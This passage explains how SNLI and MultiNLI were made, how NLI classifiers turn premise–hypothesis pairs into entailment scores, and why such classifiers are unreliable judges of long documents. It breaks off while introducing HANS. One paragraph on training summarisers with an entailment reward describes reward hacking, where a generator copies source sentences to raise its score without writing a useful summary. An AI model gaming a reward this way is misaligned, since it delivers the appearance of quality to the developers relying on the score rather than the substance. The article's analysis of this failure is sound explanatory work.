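# SNLI and MultiNLI as training data for entailment classifiers, and how well those classifiers judge long documents

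## What does it mean for one text to entail another, and how does a classifier judge it?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true or false. Assuming the premise is true, the pair is labelled *entailment* if the hypothesis must also be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if the premise doesn't determine either. The task dates back to a series of public contests called "recognising textual entailment", which began in 2005. Entrants at first answered only yes or no, and the fourth edition introduced the three labels in 2008 (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026).

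Developers have trained many NLI classifiers on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of English sentence pairs. They have since used such classifiers to judge whether a whole document supports a summary or an answer, and have used the scores as rewards when training text generators. A document is a very different input from a sentence. Whether the classifiers' judgements are still reliable on documents depends a good deal on what the classifiers compute and what their training labels meant.

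One example from the making of SNLI covers all three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed their writers the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). This premise entails "There are animals outdoors." It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", since the dogs could be old and the caption mentions no stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", provided both sentences describe the same photo, because a dog cannot run and sit at once.

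### Strict entailment and the ordinary reader

In NLI, "entailment" has a slightly less strict meaning than it has in logic. Formal logic considers only the form of the sentences, so "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the two adjectives mean. Semantic entailment holds the meanings of the words fixed and requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible world where the premise is true. By that test, "Tom is thin" also entails "Tom is not overweight", which does not follow from form alone.

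In the most cited working definition in NLI, written by Ido Dagan and collaborators, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical person reading the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most probably true. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) uses examples to show that a pair of sentences can meet either this definition or the strict one without meeting the other. The premise "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" does not strictly entail "Some of the passengers died in the crash", because the premise would still be true if everybody had lived. But a reader infers the deaths, assuming that a writer who knew that everybody had lived would have said so. Conversely, "Oswego is the capital of New York" strictly entails that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas, because any sentence entails any tautology, but no reader would draw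 that conclusion from it.

Korman and colleagues also find a fault in "most probably". If a text states that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, a reader will think he most probably lost, but the text doesn't establish that he did. They instead require that a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is highly probable. This requirement suits checking summaries well, because a summary stating that John lost would report an outcome that the source never gives.

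Readers also use background knowledge to judge entailment. Most people will infer "There are Algerians in France" from "There are Algerians in Paris", although the inference is logically valid only with the added premise that Paris is in France. A chemist will infer "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" from "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", but most other people will not. Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment in this sense is relative to a group of readers.

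In classical logic, adding a sentence to the premise never cancels an entailment, but for ordinary readers it can. Korman and colleagues give the example of a passage from a children's book that ends by saying the tree was happy. The passage plainly entails that the tree was happy, until the next sentence adds "But not really." This can't happen when the premise is a single sentence, but in a document the cancelling sentence may be pages away from the one it cancels.

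If typical readers set the standard for entailment, the standard is unclear where they disagree. The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* shows five people's labels for the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the pair is labeled neutral. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) objects that most NLI research still assumes one true label per pair, even though such disagreements follow reproducible patterns. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the use of majority labels "entailment by democracy". They think it is reasonable for studying how people use language, but point out that it doesn't establish which inferences are correct, so a model could do well by copying common mistakes.

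Classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI miss many entailments that the definition includes. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) separated what a text states explicitly from what it only implies. In one of their premises, a shopper curses himself for forgetting his bag and tells the clerk he needs to buy one. It is explicit that he needs to buy a bag and implied that the shop doesn't give bags away. They fine-tuned the same large language model separately on SNLI and MultiNLI, then tested both versions on explicit and implied entailments. The SNLI version recognised 94.3% of the explicit entailments and 50.0% of the implied ones, and the MultiNLI version recognised 96.5% and 52.8%.

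Havaldar and colleagues attribute this to scarcity, estimating that only 9.3% of the entailments in SNLI and 3.7% of those in MultiNLI are implied. Those estimates come from another classifier, and a hand count suggests a higher figure for SNLI. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, reports that 47 of 100 sampled SNLI pairs, 17 of them entailments, require world knowledge, such as knowing that making a snow angel means playing in snow. Havaldar and colleagues list world knowledge as one source of implied entailment, so the two counts should be closer. Their detector was trained on conversations and social situations, and probably misses entailments like the snow-angel example. The drop from about 95% to about 50% doesn't depend on these estimates, and it means that a checker trained on these corpora may reject a summary for stating what any reader would infer.

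### From two texts to three probabilities

A widely copied design for the classifier comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the language model of the same name. Software splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It then joins them into one sequence: a classification marker, the premise, a separator marker, the hypothesis and a closing separator. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, by adding three learned vectors that represent the token itself, the text it belongs to and its position.

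An encoder processes the whole sequence at once. It is a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with information from all the other tokens in both texts. The vector for "animals" in the hypothesis can therefore include information from "dogs" in the premise from the first layer on. Some earlier designs compressed each text into its own vector before comparing the two.

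At the top of the stack the classifier takes the final vector of the classification marker, $C$, which has 768 entries in the smaller model. (Designs vary here: *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019) averages the vectors of all the tokens.) Multiplying $C$ by a learned table of weights gives three raw scores, $z_e$ for entailment, $z_n$ for neutral and $z_c$ for contradiction. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

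$$p_e = \frac{\exp(z_e)}{\exp(z_e)+\exp(z_n)+\exp(z_c)}$$

and likewise for the other two labels. Suppose the raw scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 2.718, 2.226 and 1.221, which add up to 6.165, so the probabilities come out as 0.441 for entailment, 0.361 for neutral and 0.198 for contradiction. The first of these, $p_e$, is the entailment score. Only the differences between raw scores affect it, and the three labels always share out the whole of the probability. The classifier has no fourth output for "this input makes no sense".

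Fine-tuning on labelled pairs adjusts all the weights, in both the encoder and the final layer, to make the annotators' chosen label more probable. BERT-Large reached 86.7% accuracy on MultiNLI after this fine-tuning.

Entailment scores are not calibrated, so pairs that score 0.8 are not necessarily entailed 80% of the time, especially when the texts differ from the training data. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn against reading a score as the probability that the entailment holds. Their own classifier works slightly differently, generating one of the letters e, n and c and using a softmax to compare the three letters' scores, but the warning applies generally.

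The sequence also has a maximum length. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on sequences of at most 512 tokens, including the premise, hypothesis and markers, and the model has no position vectors beyond that. Contracts in a legal benchmark that Schuster and colleagues use average about 2,400 tokens. By default, software commonly truncates text that does not fit, usually dropping the end of the document. If the supporting passage was there, "neutral" is the correct label for the text the classifier receives but not for the full document. Newer encoders accept longer sequences. The one that Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) present in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* takes 8,192 tokens, enough for most articles and many reports, though a model that accepts a long premise may still judge it poorly.

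### From a score to a verdict on a summary

Many uses need only a yes or no, so they often merge the neutral and contradiction labels into "not entailed". Bowman and colleagues did this when they ran older two-label systems on SNLI. Since the three labels are about equally common in SNLI, a system that always answers "not entailed" scores 66%.

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label can change the verdict. In the numerical example, entailment is the most probable of the three labels, so a rule that picks the most probable label accepts the hypothesis. But neutral and contradiction together have probability 0.559, so a rule that accepts only when $p_e$ exceeds one half rejects it. More generally, the user sets a threshold $T$ and accepts whenever $p_e > T$. A higher threshold accepts fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones. Schuster and colleagues use 0.5 when they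 have no data from the target domain and otherwise tune the threshold on labelled examples. On DocNLI, a benchmark of document-length pairs with two labels, tuning the threshold on a small part of the development data raised their classifier's F1 from 0.35 to 0.41 without changing its weights. (F1 combines the share of accepted pairs that are truly entailed with the share of truly entailed pairs that the classifier accepts.)

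Checking a summary fits this format directly, with the source document as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. To check an answer, one first combines it with its question into a statement, so that "How many moons has Mars?" and "two" become "Mars has two moons". The check tests for factual consistency, which means that the source supports every claim in the text.

If a summary's source must entail every claim in it, a neutral claim counts as an error. Suppose a news story reports that a council approved a bridge on Tuesday, and the summary adds that the vote was unanimous. The story doesn't contradict this, but people read a summary as a report of what the source contains, and the summary invented the unanimous vote. Even if nine other statements in the summary are supported, that one invention means the summary as a whole is not entailed.

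Factual consistency differs from truth. Korman and colleagues give the example that "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", which is false. A summary of the first sentence that contained the second would still be consistent. Conversely, if a summary silently corrects a wrong date in its source, it is true but inconsistent, and a good entailment classifier should mark it down. The distinction blurs a little when a summary relies on readers' own knowledge, for example by using "France" where the source has only "Paris".

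To measure how well a checker does, plain accuracy misleads whenever one kind of case is rare. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on consistent texts and the accuracy on inconsistent ones:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{consistent texts accepted}}{\text{all consistent texts}} + \frac{\text{inconsistent texts rejected}}{\text{all inconsistent texts}}\right)$$

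If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent, a checker that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A checker that accepts 80 of the 90 consistent summaries and rejects 6 of the 10 inconsistent ones has a lower accuracy, 86%, but a higher balanced accuracy, 74.4%. The best NLI-based checker in *SummaC* (2021), an early benchmark for this use, also averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy over six datasets.

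Besides grading finished text, an entailment score can be used to filter out inconsistent outputs and augment training data, two uses mentioned in *TRUE* (2022), a survey and assessment of consistency metrics. Developers can also train a generator directly on the score. The generator, called the policy, writes a summary, a reward model scores it, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the reward goes up but the quality its designers wanted does not. This can easily happen with an entailment reward, because a source entails almost any sentence copied from it word for word, even one that is useless as a summary. The classifier's mistakes can also lead to reward hacking, because training reinforces high-scoring outputs even when the scores are wrong.

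## What do SNLI and MultiNLI contain, and how were they made?

Before 2015, no hand-labelled NLI dataset was large enough to train a neural network well. Each set from the "recognising textual entailment" contests had fewer than a thousand examples. SICK, made for a 2014 contest, had 4,500 training pairs, but its partly automatic construction left spurious patterns in the data. The Denotation Graph held millions of pairs labelled entirely by software, and Bowman and colleagues thought it too noisy to be more than a supplement. They made SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, with human-written sentences, human labels and about a hundred times as many pairs as any comparable resource.

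### Captions without photos

SNLI's premises are photo captions. Nearly all come from Flickr30k, an earlier collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photos. Crowd workers rather than the photographers wrote the captions, which therefore describe little beyond what is visible.

Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three more captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses. For most SNLI pairs, the label therefore reflects what the writer intended, and nobody labeled the finished pair separately. Because workers wrote one caption of each kind, the three labels are equally common. Because they never saw the photo,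 the labels could depend only on the text and general knowledge.

SNLI has 570,152 pairs: 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (comparing and tuning models) and 10,000 for testing. Premises average 14.1 tokens and hypotheses 8.3. Workers kept the hypotheses they wrote about as short as the task allowed, most often around seven words. The corpus uses only 37,026 distinct words.

Annotators often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a detail. In Bowman's hand count of 100 pairs, nine hypotheses insert a modifier into something close to the premise, as when "There is a duck" becomes "There is a duck in a pond", and eight of the nine are neutral. The invented unanimous vote in the council summary adds a detail in the same way. Training on SNLI teaches a classifier the distinction that a summary checker needs, but only for captions.

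### Did one boat sink, or two?

Captions also helped with a problem in earlier datasets. The correct label for a pair can depend on whether both sentences describe the same event, and the sentences may not make this clear. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and another reporting that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they report different ones, since both can then be true.

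Neither assumption works as a general rule. If annotators assume that two sentences describe different events, they will find almost no contradictions except between sweeping universal claims. If they assume that the sentences always describe the same event, then "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event can't be both. The same problem arises with people and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

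SNLI makes the same-event assumption natural by having both sentences describe one photo. A worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume it is the only dog there, and can contradict the caption by writing that the dog is running.

Because SNLI treats the premise and hypothesis as captions of the same photo, it labels some pairs as contradictions even though both sentences could easily be true. In one pair, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction. Bowman's sample of 100 pairs also includes two whose hypotheses have nothing to do with their premises, and both are labeled contradiction. The same-photo assumption gives wrong answers on news articles, which report many events. A sentence about the school budget doesn't contradict a claim about a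 bridge, but a classifier that has learned this assumption from SNLI may report that it does.

### How far the annotators agreed

To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues gave about 57,000 pairs, a tenth of the corpus, to four more annotators each. After catching some workers guessing at random, they restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. Each checked pair has five labels, including the writer's own. A label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label, which is treated as correct. About 2% of pairs had no such majority, and researchers normally leave these out.

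All five labels were the same for 58.3% of the checked pairs, and an individual label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. The gold label matched the one the writer intended in 91.2% of pairs. In the other 8.8%, either the other annotators outvoted the writer or no label had a majority. Every development and test pair was checked this way, but more than 510,000 training pairs have only the writer's label. If those are about as reliable as the checked pairs, about 45,000 of them have a label that a vote would not have confirmed.

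Raw agreement flatters annotators a little, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. For a single label $j$ it is

$$\kappa_j = \frac{P_j - p_j}{1 - p_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the share of all votes that went to label $j$, and $P_j$ is the probability that a second annotator chooses $j$ for a pair when a first annotator has done so. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In SNLI it is 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Since the labels are about equally common, $p_j$ is close to one third, and solving for $P_j$ gives more intuitive figures. When one annotator calls a pair a contradiction, another agrees about 85% of the time. For entailment it is 81%, and for neutral 73%.

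Neutral probably comes last because it lies between the other two. People who doubt an entailment or a contradiction choose neutral instead, while few pairs make anyone hesitate between entailment and contradiction. For the premise "An older and younger man smiling", one worker wrote a hypothesis about two men laughing at cats on the floor. The premise mentions no cats, but one annotator labeled the hypothesis an entailment, while four labeled it neutral.

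This is an awkward weakness for judging summaries, where the line between entailment and neutral decides whether a claim passes.

### Ten genres instead of one

Captions made agreement easier but limited the range of language. They seldom mention when something happened, what someone believes or what ought to happen. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) kept SNLI's method but changed the premises to cover more of the language. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English. Nine of the genres come from the Open American National Corpus (OANC), a free collection of speech and writing. The tenth is fiction by Isaac Asimov, Agatha Christie and others.

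The training data covers only five genres: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The development and test sets include these and five more: the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and *Verbatim*, a magazine about language. Test pairs from the training genres form the *matched* set and the rest form the *mismatched* set, so a model's mismatched score measures how well it classifies pairs from genres it wasn't trained on.

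Williams and colleagues recruited 387 workers and wrote five versions of the instructions to suit different genres. The non-fiction version asks for one sentence that is definitely correct about the situation or event in the premise, one that might be correct and one that is definitely incorrect. It keeps the same-event assumption, though there is no longer a photo to support it. The researchers had feared that the boat problem would return with abstract text. To their surprise, after some trial and error with the wording, annotators agreed almost exactly as often as they had on captions.

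An earlier draft by Williams and colleagues includes the full instructions for non-fiction. The example answer for "might be correct" starts from a line about a magazine's annual technology awards and adds a cash prize for the best-dressed agent. Workers also had to ignore anything they knew about the particular people and events in a line and rely on general beliefs about the world, much as one must when checking for factual consistency.

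The change of genre broadened the language. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs and in 28% of MultiNLI's. Verbs of belief rise from under 1% to 19%, negation from 5% to 31% and pronouns from 34% to 68%. MultiNLI's premises average 22.3 tokens, with genre averages from 14.4 in fiction to 28.3 in *Verbatim*. The longest premise has 401 words and the longest hypothesis 70.

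| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Photo captions | Sentences from ten genres |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development and test pairs | 10,000 each | 20,000 each |
| Mean premise length | 14.1 tokens | 22.3 tokens |
| Premises parsed as full sentences | 74% | 91% |
| All five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual label matches gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label matches writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
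| No majority label | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Licence | Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 | Mostly the OANC's permissive licence; fiction is under Creative Commons licences or in the US public domain |

The table shows three example pairs from each corpus. Its last column shows how many of the four additional annotators chose the gold label.

| Source | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Agreed |
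|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | Entailment | 4 |
| SNLI | An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | Neutral | 3 |
| SNLI | A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people. | A man is driving down a lonely road. | Contradiction | 4 |
| MultiNLI, 9/11 report | At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11 | The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11. | Entailment | 4 |
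| MultiNLI, *Slate* | I am a lacto-vegetarian. | I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy. | Neutral | 3 |
| MultiNLI, face-to-face | Met my first girlfriend that way. | I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later. | Contradiction | 3 |

### Training on one corpus, testing on the other

The two corpora use the same method and labels, and their annotators agreed at similar rates. The same three authors suggest on their website, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, that for many purposes one could treat the two as a single larger corpus. But their experiments show that a model trained on one can do badly on the other.

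The study used ESIM, which was then close to the best design for SNLI. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI's test set when trained on SNLI, and 60.7% when trained on MultiNLI. Part of that gap arose because the MultiNLI-trained model was weaker overall, scoring only 72.3% on MultiNLI's own matched test set. But SNLI has shorter, simpler sentences and was much easier for all the models in the study to learn. A model that had learned entailment in general from MultiNLI should therefore have scored higher on SNLI's captions than on that test set. This one scored almost 12 points lower.

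The published paper describes the opposite test only in words, but the earlier draft includes the numbers. Williams and colleagues used a very simple model that adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence. They trained separate copies on a sample of SNLI and on each of the five MultiNLI training genres. The SNLI copy scored 73.9% on SNLI but only 44.4% to 48.1% on the ten MultiNLI genres, where guessing would score about a third. The copies trained on a MultiNLI genre scored at least 51.7% on all ten, including the genres they had not seen. The SNLI sample was about as large as a single genre's training set, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

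ESIM scored almost the same on MultiNLI's matched genres (72.3%) as on its mismatched ones (72.1%), so something about captions in particular must cause the trouble. The draft points to sentence structure, since SNLI is full of captions that present a scene and MultiNLI has few of them. Another possible cause is the same-photo rule, and an experiment in the SNLI paper offers some support for it. Bowman and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained network on SICK, where it scored 46.7% and labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. A model that assumes both sentences describe one scene would be likely to make that mistake. Bowman and colleagues say only that the way each project presented the task to its annotators may be responsible.

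Further training the same network on SICK's own 4,500 pairs raised its accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone. So the network had learned a good deal from SNLI that applied to other sentences, but it needed examples from SICK to learn how that dataset's labels were divided. Adaptation failed on a contest dataset with only 800 training examples, so a few hundred labelled cases may not be enough to adapt a checker to a new kind of document.

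These were small networks that learned almost everything from the NLI data. Pretraining on large amounts of text, as in BERT, raised scores but did not remove the problem. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in which BERT's accuracy also dropped significantly on inferences unlike those in its training set.

### Uses and scores in 2025 and 2026

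Both corpora remain in regular use. Developers of new encoders still report MultiNLI accuracy as a standard test, and some also train models on MultiNLI before training them on other tasks, as *ModernELECTRA* (2026) does for three smaller tasks. Classifiers trained on SNLI or MultiNLI are easy to download, and *MERGE* (2025), a test of generalisation, covers more than half a dozen of them.

Developers of large language models (LLMs) have mostly stopped using the two corpora. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that, among major LLM releases up to late 2024, only GPT-3's reported any NLI score, so recent figures for LLMs come mainly from outside researchers. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026) tested fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs on the same development pairs. The LLM prompts contained an instruction to answer with one of the three labels,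 but no examples.

| Model | Method | SNLI | MultiNLI (matched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, 355 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 93.1% | 90.6% |
| ELECTRA-small, 14 million parameters | Fine-tuned | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 87.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Prompted | 66.7% | 65.6% |

Fine-tuned models have scored slightly higher on MultiNLI. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists 91.1% for the large version of DeBERTa, another encoder, and a 2019 result of 92.2% for T5, a model that writes out the label as text. On SNLI, the Stanford NLP Group's table of published results rises from 78.2% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021, with no higher result listed after that.

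Models may have little left to gain on MultiNLI. A single annotator's label matches the gold label 88.7% of the time, and that figure is inflated because the annotator's own vote helped decide the gold label. A model with 92% accuracy therefore predicts the gold label better than a typical annotator does. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model got wrong and found all of them open to some interpretation. In one premise, a speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's. The hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign "the best". MultiNLI's label is neutral, but the model answered entailment, as did 66 of 100 people in a later relabelling.

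Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, concentrated on such pairs. Nine LLMs from 2024 and 2025 judged 1,000 pairs from each corpus, with equal numbers of low, medium and high disagreement among 100 annotators. The best model matched the annotators' majority label on 84.2% of the SNLI pairs and 71.8% of the MultiNLI pairs. These scores are lower than those in the table because the pairs are harder than average, so they don't show that newer models are worse at NLI.

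Prompted and fine-tuned models face the same ambiguous pairs, so disagreement can't fully explain why prompted models do worse. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the unwritten habits of a dataset's annotators. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the classifiers from 24 research papers with a commercial model that needs no training. It scored lower than the classifiers on 34 of 46 test sets, and for 18 of those they attribute the gap mainly to an annotation convention that the label's name doesn't reveal. Neither SNLI nor MultiNLI was among the test sets, but SNLI's same-photo rule is a convention of this kind. Someone who sees only the word "contradiction" wouldn't know that a race car and a lonely road must be in the same photo. Writing the conventions into the questions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average.

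*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports another result that fits this account. It tested several LLMs on MultiNLI and on Adversarial NLI, a corpus whose writers tried to fool classifiers. One model scored 77.9% on Adversarial NLI and lower on MultiNLI. If MultiNLI were simply the easier test of reasoning, the model should have scored higher on it.

### What the pairs leave out

Few premises in either corpus are longer than one sentence. MultiNLI's premises come from longer texts, but the workers saw each one alone. In the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way", the words "that way" refer to something earlier in the conversation that no annotator read. The corpora contain few examples that require following a reference from one sentence to the next or combining facts from different paragraphs. Even pronouns in the hypothesis that refer back to the premise are rare in SNLI, with three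 cases in Bowman's sample of 100. Aluguvelly limited the training input to 128 tokens for premise and hypothesis together, which is ample for nearly all of these pairs but would hold only about a paragraph of a news story.

The corpora also contain almost no irrelevant material. Workers wrote each hypothesis in response to its premise, so a model never has to find one useful sentence among fifty others. Aluguvelly's main experiment gives a small indication of how irrelevant words affect a model. He added a slang filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the end of each hypothesis, which leaves its meaning unchanged. ELECTRA-small's accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.1% to 80.2%, and many of the new errors were false contradictions. RoBERTa-large lost only 3.4 points. When Aluguvelly included pairs with these fillers in the training data, ELECTRA-small's accuracy recovered completely. A short filler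 in a hypothesis is very different from forty irrelevant sentences in a premise, but ELECTRA-small had evidently learned to treat every word as evidence, and it stopped doing so once its training data included irrelevant words.

People wrote all the hypotheses in both corpora to fit a label. A summariser, by contrast, makes mistakes by accident, often in a sentence that follows the source closely except for one changed name or number, or two swapped roles. Such near-copies are scarce in both corpora. Only 1.6% of SNLI's hypotheses and 1.2% of MultiNLI's differ from the premise by adding, replacing or reordering a single word. Bowman and colleagues noticed that all their first models missed a swap of roles, accepting "A man bit a dog" as entailed by a premise in which a German shepherd bites a man wearing padded arm protection.

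## What do classifiers learn from these corpora besides entailment?

People who have to write a sentence to fit a label rely on a few habits, which leave patterns in the wording. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", SNLI's entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one adds that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family", and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) uses this set to illustrate three habits. Writers made entailed hypotheses vaguer than the premise, added a purpose or a detail to create neutral ones, and negated something to create contradictions. Researchers call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts.

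A classifier that has learned these habits can often get the label right without comparing the two sentences. It will score well on the corpus's test set, which came from the same writing task, but the habits won't help it judge a summary that wasn't written to fit a label.

To find the clue words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $l$:

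$$\text{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

A word's PMI with a label is zero if hypotheses containing the word have that label as often as hypotheses in general do, and positive if they have it more often. The researchers first added 100 to the raw counts, so that a word seen only five times, always in contradictions, would have a PMI close to zero. In SNLI, "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" are associated with entailment, because they describe the beaches, guitars and dogs in the captions in more general terms. Across the two corpora, modifiers such as "tall" and "popular" are associated with neutral, as are superlatives and "because". "Nobody", "no" and "never" are associated with contradiction. In SNLI, so are "sleeping", since someone asleep isn't doing what the caption describes, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos are of dogs.

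Any single word helps a classifier guess the label of only a small share of examples. The five words that most strongly suggest contradiction each appear in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MultiNLI's. Length is a more widespread clue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer, perhaps because many writers deleted words from the premise.

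SNLI's writers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions, where the example about two dogs has "animals outdoors" in the entailed hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

### Guessing the label without the premise

If the hypothesis contains clues to the label, a classifier that never receives the premise should still beat chance. Gururangan and colleagues tested this with fastText, a simple program that uses only which words and pairs of adjacent words occur. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* with a neural network that processes the words in order. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial NLI* with RoBERTa, training it on the hypotheses of both corpora together. The baseline in the table is the accuracy from always choosing the most common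 label.

| Test data | Baseline | fastText | Poliak and colleagues' network | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% | 62.0% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 62.0% |

Classifiers can guess two thirds of SNLI's test labels from clues in the hypothesis alone. MultiNLI's mix of genres weakens these clues but doesn't remove them. RoBERTa is by far the strongest of the three models and also the best at predicting labels from the hypothesis alone, which suggests that better pretraining makes the clues easier to exploit.

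When a classifier guesses the correct label without seeing the premise, that isn't always a sign of a flaw. Poliak and colleagues also tested a dataset whose hypotheses state, for example, that some experts were sentient, which anyone can judge without a premise. But in their SNLI counts, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, even though the word doesn't make a sentence false.

Captions themselves don't seem to be the cause. Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE) also uses captions from Flickr30k, but its makers produced the hypotheses by simplifying existing captions, and people labelled the pairs afterwards. Given only the hypotheses, Poliak and colleagues' network scored 42.4% on MPE, the same as the baseline. MPE has only about 10,000 pairs, so the network had less to learn from, but individual words were also weaker clues to the label. In SNLI, the ten words most strongly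 associated with each label appeared with that label at least 81% of the time, while in MPE many of the top ten did so only 50 to 60% of the time.

These experiments show that the clues exist, but not that an ordinary classifier relies on them when it also has the premise. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had not, then ran three full NLI models on both. The best model scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on its hard ones. On matched MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The hard pairs may also include more ambiguous or mislabelled examples, which could explain part of the gap.

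*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) removes most of that doubt by replacing the premises with uninformative ones and scoring the answers against the original labels. A classifier that relied on the premise should then score at chance on both easy and hard hypotheses. RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on the easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, where it fell below chance, as expected if it was following misleading clues. An alternative method that judges the hypothesis against a picture of the premise stayed close to chance on the hard hypotheses.

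This is the more worrying result for anyone checking documents, because a passage unrelated to the claim is also an uninformative premise. The classifier should answer "neutral", but its answer may depend on whether the claim contains the word "never".

### Mistaking shared words for entailment

Another shortcut uses the premise, but only to check for matching words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A classifier could therefore learn to accept any hypothesis made up of the premise's words, regardless of their order. That would explain why the first SNLI models accepted "A man bit a dog" as entailed by a premise in which the dog bit the man.

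In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS to test for three versions of this shortcut. A classifier using the *lexical overlap* heuristic accepts any hypothesis built from the premise's words. The *subsequence* heuristic also requires those words to form an unbroken run in the premise, and the *constituent* heuristic also requires that run to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

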